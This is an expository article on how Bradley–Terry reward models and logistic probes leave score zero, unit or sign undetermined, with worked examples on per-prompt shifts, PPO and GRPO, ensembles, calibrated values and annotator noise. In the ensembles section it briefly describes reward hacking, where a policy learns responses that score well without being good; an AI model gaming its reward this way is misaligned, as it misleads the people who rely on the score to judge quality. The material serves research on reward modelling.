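# Scale and invariance ambiguities in learned reward models and probes

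## Reward models, probes and the quantities their training leaves undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains to produce responses that score highly. A probe is a much smaller model, usually linear, that reads a quantity from another network's internal activations (the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output). For example, a researcher might train a probe to tell whether the network is processing a true or a false statement.

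Reward models and probes both output numerical scores, but a response that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 3, and a score below zero is not necessarily bad. Training lowers a loss, a measure of error, and many different scoring functions give the same value of the usual loss for reward models. The same is true of the losses for some probes. The training data can therefore leave the score's zero point, its unit or (for some probes) its sign undetermined. How much harm this does depends on how people use the score.

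### The two losses

The standard loss for reward models goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the version now in use. Each item i has a positive strength p(i), and a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so one writes the strength as e^r(i) and lets the network produce r(i). The formula becomes

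P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The Bradley–Terry loss on a comparison that A won is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is small if A had a much higher score than B and large if B had a much higher score than A. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all comparisons.

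A logistic probe uses the same function on one item at a time. Let h be the vector of activations for an item, and let y be its label, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The probe has a weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and an intercept b:

z = w·h + b, with P(y = 1) = σ(z)

loss = −[y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))].

Training a probe changes only w and b; the network under study stays fixed. The probe applies σ to a single score, while a reward model applies it to the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The input to σ determines whether training fixes the zero point of the score. If the probe is trained on pairs instead of single items, the quantity inside σ becomes (w·h(A) + b) − (w·h(B) + b). The intercept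 b cancels, so training on pairs cannot determine it.

### A shift, worked by hand

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Here are three scoring functions, with the loss of each on those comparisons (in natural logarithms) and the result of using it in some way.

| Scores of A, B, C | Loss on the three comparisons | Average loss | Best response | Best after taking 1.5 off A | Responses above 3 |
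|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.313, 0.313, 0.127 | 0.251 | A | B | none |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.313, 0.313, 0.127 | 0.251 | A | B | A, B, C |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.127, 0.127, 0.018 | 0.091 | A | A | A |

Adding 5 to each of the scores 2, 1 and 0 gives 7, 6 and 5. Both sets of scores have exactly the same loss because the differences between scores are the same, for example 7 − 6 = 2 − 1. The losses would still be equal if the annotators had given the opposite answers or made a million comparisons.

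An invariance is a change to the scoring function that leaves the training loss exactly the same. Adding the same number to every score, called a shift, is an invariance of the Bradley–Terry loss. The number can even differ from prompt to prompt if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Doubling the scores changes the loss, as the bottom row of the table shows.

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would leave only one possible value for it. Comparisons can identify the gap between the scores of A and B but not the score of A, so the scores are often called identifiable "up to a shift". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by treating a data source as a function f from the true reward function to the data it would generate.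 If f(R1) = f(R2), no data from that source can distinguish R1 from R2, so f sorts all reward functions into groups whose members the data can't tell apart. Let g be a quantity computed from the reward, such as the best response. The ambiguity is harmless for computing g if all members of a group give the same g. In the table, "best response" meets this condition and "responses above 3" does not.

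Which changes count as invariances depends on the formula, and a modest alteration can add to them. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, so as to record how much people disagree about it, and sets

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that this probability survives a shift of r and also survives multiplying r and s together by any positive number. The unit has gone the way of the zero. The Bradley–Terry formula escapes this because its noise has a fixed size.

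### Two problems that resemble an invariance

An identifiable quantity can still be estimated badly. Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 1, so that annotators choose A 73% of the time. Ten independent comparisons of A with B estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.7, which is too imprecise to be much use, and a thousand reduce the error to about 0.07. More comparisons reduce this error, but they cannot determine a constant shift in the rewards.

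Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study what determines how quickly more comparisons improve the learned scores. Their bound on accuracy depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true gap between two responses, and a small error won't reverse a large gap. Connectivity measures how firmly the comparisons tie the responses to each other. For a fixed list of items, it reduces to a standard measure of how hard the graph of comparisons is to cut in two. In their simulations, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.242 with 128 comparisons to 0.098 with about 131,000. They also trained scorers on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two safety-oriented datasets had large margins but poor connectivity to the test set, and reached 74% and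 75% accuracy. A third, with smaller margins and far better connectivity, reached 78%, and UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82%. This ordering matches the theory, though four datasets that also differ in subject matter are limited evidence for it.

Sparse comparisons between groups of items make their relative scores hard to estimate, and a complete lack of them leaves those scores undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, describes a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code. The scores in each group can then be shifted by a separate constant without changing the fit to the data. The paper also gives the classical condition for estimating Bradley–Terry scores from a fixed list of items, which is that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every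 item to every other. The worked example breaks this condition because C never wins, so doubling the scores lowered the loss and every further doubling would lower it again. Real preference data often break it too, with one hard verdict per pair. According to *ResponseRank*, the score gaps stay finite largely because neural networks are smooth and give similar scores to similar responses.

The other problem is that a model's weights can change without changing its function. Reward models commonly compute the score with a linear layer on the language model's final hidden state. Doubling every number in that hidden state and halving every weight in the linear layer leaves each response's score the same. Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026) give a small example from computational biology in *Gaugefixer*. A model scores one-letter sequences with a constant, a parameter for the letter A and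 a parameter for the letter B. The parameters (0, 0, 2), in that order, give A a score of 0 and B a score of 2. So do (1, −1, 1) and, more generally, (z, −z, 2 − z) for any z. No data could determine z, because every value of z gives the same scores.

Different weights can produce the same score. This doesn't affect people who use only the score, but it misleads those who interpret individual weights or compare the weights of two models. Adding a constant to every score, by contrast, changes the function itself, so it affects anyone who filters responses by a cut-off.

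### What kind of scale a score is

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before reward models existed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) responded to a British committee that had failed, after seven years, to agree on whether sensation can be measured. He proposed classifying scales by the transformations that leave them equally valid.

Temperature illustrates the main types of measurement scale. If you can only tell which of two objects is hotter, you have an ordinal scale, and any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which fix both the order and the relative size of gaps. You convert between them with an affine transformation, which replaces u with c·u + b, where c is positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60 °C is twice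 as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale, which has a true zero and leaves only the unit to choose.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful only if its truth stays the same under every permitted transformation of the scale. "Today's maximum was 1.10 times yesterday's" is not meaningful, because it is true for 110 and 100 °F but false for the same temperatures in Celsius, where the ratio is 1.15. A statement about the ratio of two temperature differences is meaningful, because subtraction cancels the zero point and division cancels the unit.

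In the logistic form, Bradley–Terry scores lie on a difference scale, which is stricter than an interval scale because the unit is fixed and only the zero is free. Clocks in different time zones are similar, since they measure the same hour but show different times. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. That distribution has a scale parameter of 1, so one point of score equals one unit of the annotator noise, measured by that parameter.

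Different uses ask for different amounts of this structure.

Sun and colleagues observe that any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough to pick the best of several responses. Scores of 100, 1 and −40 would work as well as 2, 1 and 0, because only their order matters.

Subtracting a length penalty from a reward, or adding the scores of two reward models, requires a unit because it trades points of one quantity for points of another. In the table, subtracting 1.5 from A's score makes B the winner under both 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5, but leaves A the winner under 4, 2, 0. Averaging also requires a unit, since one large gain can outweigh several small losses.

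A threshold, such as a rule that blocks every response scoring below 3 or a probe alarm set at a given reading, depends on both the zero and the unit of the scale, except that a threshold at exactly zero doesn't depend on the unit. The last column of the table shows three different answers for three scoring functions that rank the responses identically.

### The test that every remedy must pass

People have proposed several ways to recover the missing quantities. A consistency check uses only relations among the model's own outputs; an anchor is an item or threshold whose value comes from outside; calibration data are labelled examples that map finished scores to probabilities or help to choose a threshold. All of them face the same requirement: **a check or dataset can remove an invariance only if its own value changes under that transformation.**

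Let L(u) be the training loss of a scoring function u, and let t be an invariance, so that L(t(u)) = L(u) for every u. Let K(u) be the value of the remedy, meaning the size of the violation if the remedy is a check and the loss on the new data if it is a dataset. If K(t(u)) = K(u) for every u as well, then any criterion built from L and K, such as L + λK with some weight λ, has the same value at u and t(u), so it cannot distinguish them and the ambiguity remains. A remedy that works must therefore have K(t(u)) ≠ K(u) for some u. Skalse and colleagues prove the more general result that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's invariances, so later processing cannot remove the ambiguity.

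Adding 5 to every score changes the scores of responses A, B and C from 2, 1, 0 to 7, 6, 5 but leaves the differences between them the same. Checking that the scores are transitive (if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C) therefore can't distinguish the two sets, and neither can ten million more comparisons of the same three responses. A single label on one response can. If a person marks C as acceptable, the logistic loss −log σ(r(C)) is 0.693 when C scores 0 and 0.007 when C scores 5.

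Fang and colleagues add anchor labels for whether a response's quality exceeds a threshold τ, an event that the Gaussian model gives probability Φ((r − τ)/s). Shifting r changes this probability, and so does rescaling r and s together, unless τ is zero. One threshold still leaves r and s undetermined, however, because replacing r by τ + c(r − τ) and s by c·s stretches the scale around τ without changing the probability or any pairwise preference. A second threshold at a different value rules out this transformation, and Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds suffice.

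A rule that removes the shift ambiguity must react to a shift, but this requirement is easy to meet. For example, a rule that scores must sum to zero meets it, since 2, 1, 0 sum to 3 and 7, 6, 5 sum to 18. The rule turns both sets into 1, 0, −1. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) imposes this constraint to make the scores unique. Choosing one representative from a set of equivalent solutions by a rule, without adding information about the world, is called gauge fixing, a term borrowed from physics. This convention is often useful because two models become comparable once both follow it.

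The sum-to-zero rule sets zero at the average score for the set, so a score doesn't show whether a response is good. If responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the rule changes their scores to 1, 0 and −1, even if all three are terrible. Adding a fourth response that scores −7 on the original scale changes the scores of A, B and C to 3, 2 and 1. C's score rises from −1 to +1 although C hasn't changed. The sum is zero for any set of responses, so it isn't a measurement in the way that a person's label of C as acceptable is, since that person could have marked C unacceptable.

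A convention is enough to fix the biologists' parameters. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* states that differences along gauge freedoms have no biological meaning "even in principle". The zero of a reward score is different because there usually is a fact about which responses are acceptable, and the comparisons don't contain it.

Real remedies can mix the two. Fang and colleagues build their anchor labels from an external reward model or from judges' ratings. They subtract the average score over the training set, then place thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the centered scores. The labels carry information about where each response stands relative to the rest, but their zero is the average training response. Whether a score above zero means "acceptable" depends on how good that average response was, and subtracting the average removes this information.

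## The undetermined zero: a separate shift for every prompt

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so a different shift b(x) can be added to the reward for each prompt x without changing the Bradley–Terry loss. A dataset with 100,000 prompts therefore leaves 100,000 constants undetermined rather than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

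### Two prompts, worked by hand

Suppose the first prompt has responses A and B, which score 2 and 1, and the second has responses C and D, which score −1 and −3. Annotators preferred A to B and C to D. Adding 5 to both scores for the second prompt gives C and D scores of 4 and 2.

| | Scores 2, 1 and −1, −3 | Scores 2, 1 and 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Best response to each prompt | A and C | A and C |
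| Optimal policy | A 73%, C 88% | A 73%, C 88% |
| Mean score of the four responses | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| Mean score for each prompt | 1.5 and −2 | 1.5 and 3 |
| Ranking of the four responses | A, B, C, D | C, then A and D level, then B |
| Responses above 0 | A, B | A, B, C, D |

The loss, the best responses and the optimal policy (explained below) depend only on the gaps between A and B and between C and D, which are 1 and 2 in both columns. The other rows compare a score for one prompt with a score for the other, or with a fixed number. A developer who tracked the mean score would see a large improvement between the columns, and one who discarded negative scores would lose both C and D in one column and neither in the other.

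### Why the optimum stays where it is

A policy is a language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving. The policy with the highest J has a known formula,

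π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. A shift b(x) multiplies every e^(r/β) for that prompt by e^(b(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. In the table, β is 1 and the reference model gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability. Adding 5 raises Z for the second prompt from 0.21 to 31, a factor of e⁵ or about 148, and C keeps its 88%.

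Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove a more general version. Any change to a policy takes probability from some responses and gives the same amount to others, so adding the same bonus to every response doesn't affect the change. They show this also holds when the objective is the best reward among k attempts.

### Why a finite training run can still change

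In practice, training takes many small steps towards the optimum and estimates each step from a few sampled responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm for this stage, uses a second network to estimate V(x), the average reward the current policy earns on prompt x. It computes the advantage r(x, y) − V(x) and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

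Early in training, V can be badly wrong. Suppose it is 0 for the second prompt and the policy produces C and D equally often. The table shows the push on C's logit (the raw number the model converts into C's probability) under the simplest policy-gradient rule. This push is half the advantage after sampling C and minus half the advantage after sampling D.

| Scores of C and D | V | Push after sampling C | Push after sampling D | Average push |
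|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4, 2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| either pair | the pair's mean | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With scores of −1 and −3, a step that samples C makes C less likely, even though C is the better response. With scores of 4 and 2, a step that samples D makes D more likely. The average update over many samples is the same in every row, so training with the simple rule would eventually favor C, but the shift changes how noisy the updates are. PPO differs from the simple rule in ways that can also change the average update. For example, it clips large updates, and the limit that applies depends on the sign of the advantage.

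Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe this mismatch between the two stages of training in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for equivalent rewards, but PPO can make different updates for them on the same batch, given the same initial V. The initial V matters because the advantages would match if V(x) started higher by exactly b(x). In practice, one value network has to learn the shifts for all prompts during the run, which is harder than learning a single constant.

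Their alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy using the difference between their rewards, so b(x) cancels and V is unnecessary. On a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 as judge preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time and to the starting model's 69% of the time. P3O also updates on whole responses, whereas PPO updates token by token. Either change could account for the gain, so these results don't show how much the shifts had hurt PPO.

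Later algorithms removed the shift in a similar way. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. C and D get +1 and −1 in both columns of the first table. Subtracting the mean is reward centering, which in principle does no harm when training a policy because the optimum does not depend on b(x).

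### Ensembles that disagree about nothing

Errors in a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good. One defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest, so that a response scores well only if every model gives it a high score.

Taking the lowest score across models is unreliable because each model's scores can be shifted separately on each prompt. Suppose model 1 gives responses E and F scores of 4 and 2, and model 2 gives them −1 and 0. The lowest scores are −1 for E and 0 for F, so F wins. Adding 5 to both of model 2's scores leaves its training loss exactly the same, but the lowest scores become 4 for E and 2 for F, so E wins. Each model still ranks E and F as before, but the combined choice changes because the minimum mostly comes from whichever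 model has the lower offset on that prompt. The spread between the models is an equally unreliable measure of uncertainty, since the same shift reduces it from 5 points to 0 for E. Averaging is safer because the shift adds 2.5 to the average for both E and F, which leaves their order the same.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, identified the problem and added a term to the loss for each training pair,

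η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. For C and D the term is 16η at scores of −1 and −3, 36η at 4 and 2, and zero at 1 and −1. It depends only on the sum, so it can pull the pair's midpoint to zero without touching the gap. This is gauge fixing: it puts all the models on one convention and adds no information about whether C and D are good responses. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent, don't need it.

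After controlling the offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues studied the disagreement that remained. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on each task. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, which a per-prompt shift cannot cause. In summarization, using a single large reward model to pick the best of many responses beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models that shared a pretraining seed and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds.

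Ensembles still failed where all the members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's outputs were in list format, against about 8% of responses in the preference data. Fixing the zero makes the members' scores comparable but doesn't correct errors they share. Averaging the scores did about as well as the more cautious rules for combining them. The study gives a clear argument that shifts can ruin an ensemble, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because it used the penalty on its preference-trained models.

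Most later work was about the compute that ensembles need and the diversity of their members. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers, ensembles of small low-rank adapters, and a method that averages the weights of several reward models. Weight averaging avoids the problem with taking the minimum, since the merged model has only one offset for each prompt. The problem remains with separate final layers, because each can have its own offset.

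### The calibrated value function

Shifts also cause problems when an algorithm accounts for uncertainty about the reward. In reinforcement learning, the standard approach when an algorithm can collect new data is optimism, which means favoring reward functions under which a lot of reward is available, because testing them is informative. When the dataset is fixed, the standard approach is pessimism. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply both approaches to preference data.

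Adding a shift b(x) to a reward model r leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but raises the return of the best policy, J*(r) = max over π of J(r, π), by the average of b(x) over prompts. In the two-prompt example, J* is 0.03 in the first column and 2.53 in the second. This makes J* a poor choice for a bonus or penalty in the reward model's training objective. An optimistic learner that minimized "loss minus α times J*" could keep lowering its objective forever by adding larger and larger constants, without learning anything about which responses people prefer.

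The calibrated value function fixes this by subtracting the average reward of a chosen policy π_cal:

J(r, π; π_cal) = E over π of r(x, y) − E over π_cal of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A shift adds the average of b(x) to both of the first two terms of the penalized gain, so it cancels. The maximum over π, J*(r; π_cal), is the largest penalized gain over π_cal that the reward function allows. If π_cal picks the two responses with equal probability, this maximum is 0.12 on the first prompt and 0.43 on the second. The second prompt's 0.43 is −1.57 + 2 before the shift and 3.43 − 3 after it.

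Value-incentivized preference optimization, which Cen and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the reward model with this quantity:

minimize: Bradley–Terry loss − sign · α · J*(r; π_cal),

with sign equal to +1 when the algorithm can collect new comparisons and −1 when it can't. Computing J* looks hopeless at first, because it involves a best policy over every possible response. The formula for the optimal policy helps. Rearranged, it gives r(x, y) = β[log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) + log Z(x)], where π_r is the best policy for r. The awkward term log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it behaves exactly like a shift and drops out, which leaves

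J*(r; π_cal) = −β · E over π_cal of [log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

The algorithm can then train the policy without building a separate reward model. It adds one term to the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy's own log-probabilities. The added term pushes the policy away from π_cal in the optimistic case and pulls it towards π_cal in the pessimistic case. For rewards that are linear in known features, and under bounds on their size, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

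The calibrated value function cancels b(x) without estimating it. Two prompts can have identical calibrated values even if π_cal gives terrible answers to one and excellent answers to the other. This is fine for choosing a policy, which depends only on the gain still available, but it means the calibrated value does not measure the absolute quality of the answers.

### Average reward and the difficulty of a prompt

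Reinforcement learning often raises a model's success on a single attempt by concentrating probability on solutions that the model could already find, so that over many attempts it may solve fewer problems than before. Matrenok and colleagues study this effect, known as sharpening. One known remedy is to train for success in at least one of k attempts. They prove that for tasks with right and wrong answers, this has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with a different penalty for each prompt:

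β_eff(x) = β / (k · (1 − p*(x))^(k−1)),

where p*(x) is the optimal policy's chance of success on one attempt. Take k = 4. A prompt that the optimal policy solves 90% of the time gets a penalty of 250β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model there. A prompt that it solves 10% of the time gets 0.34β. Training pressure moves from easy prompts to hard ones.

For graded rewards, the reference model's average reward on a prompt is a natural measure of difficulty, but it doesn't work if the reward has a free shift for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues explain in an appendix that such a shift can move a prompt's average to any value without changing the optimization problem or its solution. In the two-prompt example, the second prompt is harder than the first in one column (an average of −2 against 1.5) and easier in the other (3 against 1.5). A difference between two averages might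 therefore reflect only the choice of zeros.

Their formula for β_eff with graded rewards has the same problem, because the reward is in the numerator. Shifting a prompt's rewards changes β_eff, and some choices of zero can make it negative. An equivalent version that transforms the reward and leaves β unchanged avoids this, because a shift only adds one constant for the whole prompt, which Z(x) absorbs.

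To compare the difficulty of prompts, Matrenok and colleagues assume that all rewards lie in a fixed common range and that a given value means the same thing on every prompt, as with the fraction of test cases a program passes. Even then, they treat average reward as an informal measure of difficulty, because the reward distributions of two prompts can cross, so that neither prompt is harder at every level.

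For their coding experiments, they replaced each reward with a win rate, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt whose rewards it equals or exceeds. Win rates depend only on how rewards for the same prompt compare, so a shift can't affect them. For the same reason, the reference model's own average win rate is about one half on every prompt, so it can't be used to sort prompts by difficulty.

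### Does the zero matter if people only use rankings?

The zero doesn't matter for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, because order is enough, as Sun and colleagues observe. It also doesn't matter for the optimal policy or for methods such as GRPO and P3O, which need only the gaps between rewards within a prompt.

This stops being true once someone ranks responses to different prompts together, as developers do when they keep, say, the top-scoring 30% of all responses in a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how the offsets affect such a selection. They took 378 prompts, with four responses each, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers kept the 454 with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after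 reference centering, which subtracts each prompt's average score on twelve separately generated responses. Centering does not change the ranking of responses within a prompt.

Centering lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Responses selected by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centering replaced 23% to 50% of these responses with lower-rated ones. It also lowered ratings when two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, acted as judges.

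This is surprising because three of the six models had trained only on pairwise preferences, so their loss did not constrain b(x). Yet those three lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least about as much as the three trained on ratings. The most likely explanation is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so whatever raises the score of a good answer to one question tends to raise it for another. The way a network generalizes can make the offset informative even when the training data leave it undetermined.

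On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, almost none of the variation in the human ratings lay between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores did. A developer who relied on the models' per-prompt offsets would be sorting prompts by differences that the human raters didn't see. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2.

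Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran a controlled experiment on whether training can supply the missing offset. They trained matched reward models on groups of four rated responses, with a loss that had one part for errors within a prompt and another for the error in the prompt's mean score. They trained one version with each prompt's true mean rating, another with mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third without the second part of the loss. In the larger of two model sizes, responses selected using the version with true means were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected using the version without means, and 0.11 higher than those selected using the shuffled version. The version without means was the best at ranking responses within a prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%, so a benchmark that tests only those rankings would have favored it despite its worse selection. It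 is still unclear whether better selection leads to a better language model, since a preliminary fine-tuning comparison of raw and centered filtering found no difference.

Ratings are one way to pin down b(x), because the squared error on a rating changes when the score shifts. Sun and colleagues argue for another, collecting comparisons across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry formula works just as well for two responses to different prompts. In the two-prompt example, annotators should prefer A to C 95% of the time if the first column is right, but only 12% of the time if the second is right. A few dozen such comparisons would usually be enough to decide. But annotators would need a stable opinion on whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another, which is a stranger question than which of two summaries is clearer. Even a full set of such comparisons would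 leave one constant, shared by all the prompts, undetermined.

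## The undetermined unit: reward scale and noise in the labels

The unit of a reward score depends on the noise in people's choices, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes has a fixed size. Doubling every score changes the loss, while adding a constant to every score does not. Under the model's assumption, unlimited comparisons would therefore determine how many points separate two responses to a prompt, but not where zero lies. If a more careful group of people labels the same responses, the gaps between the scores grow, although the responses are no better or worse.

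### One true gap, two groups of annotators

Suppose each response has a true value u, and annotators choose between A and B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(β · (u(A) − u(B))).

The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the annotators pick the better response. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. (Many papers also write β for the price of the KL penalty, as in the formula for the optimal policy above. From here on, that price is λ.)

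The Bradley–Terry formula omits β, which is the same as assuming β = 1. A reward model with enough data reproduces the annotators' choice rates, which requires r(A) − r(B) = β · (u(A) − u(B)). The learned reward r is therefore β times the true value u, plus a constant.

| | Careful annotators, β = 3 | Hurried annotators, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response, true gap of 1 | 95% | 62% |
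| Learned reward gap, true gap of 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Choose the better response, true gap of 2 | 99.8% | 73% |
| Learned reward gap, true gap of 2 | 6 | 1 |

The two reward models differ six-fold in scale, and both fit their data perfectly. Comparisons identify r up to a shift, but they don't identify the value u, because r is the ratio of u to the noise scale.

Simulations can hide this ambiguity because researchers choose β, which they can't do for human annotators. They often generate labels from a "golden" reward model that stands in for human judgment. Sun and colleagues do so with the formula above, setting β to 1 by default, so a model trained on those labels has the same unit as the golden model.

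A 50–50 split is especially hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than the other answer but still get half the votes from people who didn't check for errors.

Xing shows with Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data pin down a parameter, that more votes don't help. Let Δ be the true gap and q the probability of the choice. If Δ and β are both unknown, one label contributes the matrix

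q(1 − q) · [ β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ² ],

whose determinant is β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0. A zero determinant means that there is a direction in which the data say nothing, and here it is the direction that raises Δ by 1% while lowering β by 1%. A million labels on the same pair multiply the matrix by a million and leave the determinant at zero.

Xing estimated how much β varies between real people, using an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, again a factor of six. At a gap of one step, the least reliable person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most reliable 94%. Judging angles differs greatly from judging essays, so the range for preference data could be narrower or wider.

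Response times from the same experiment offered one way around the problem. The mean fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per label, but it comes from a source other than the choices, and Xing notes that annotation platforms typically already record response times.

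### When annotators differ from each other

Comparisons can show how reliable annotators are relative to each other. If two people repeatedly judge the same pair and choose the better response 95% and 62% of the time, the log-odds of their choices are about 3 and 0.5, so their β values are in a ratio of about 6 to 1, whatever the true reward gap is. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) uses this relation to estimate each annotator's β up to a common factor. In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates, scaled so that the larger was 1, had a mean squared error of 0.061. That is a typical error of about 0.25, small enough to tell the two annotators apart but too large to show how unreliable the worse one is.

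The scale of the rewards is still undetermined when a model learns the rewards and the annotators' reliability together. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) learn both for crowdworkers, some of whom click at random or deliberately choose the worse item. Each worker has a reliability coefficient between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the rewards by c and dividing all the coefficients by c leaves every probability the same, so after each round of fitting the method centers the rewards and rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1, a step called gauge fixing. Reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient also leaves the probabilities the same, so rescaling doesn't determine the sign. Choosing the sign requires a separate assumption that most workers are honest.

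*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning items whose rewards are already known. Guessing too high can harm a learner that combines different kinds of feedback, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful. In one of its examples, a robot wrongly assumes that a person's demonstrations are close to optimal and infers a poor reward from them.

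A single β for everyone would only change the unit, but if β differs from one pair of responses to another, the ranking can be wrong. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaws in C are easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. B's large win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

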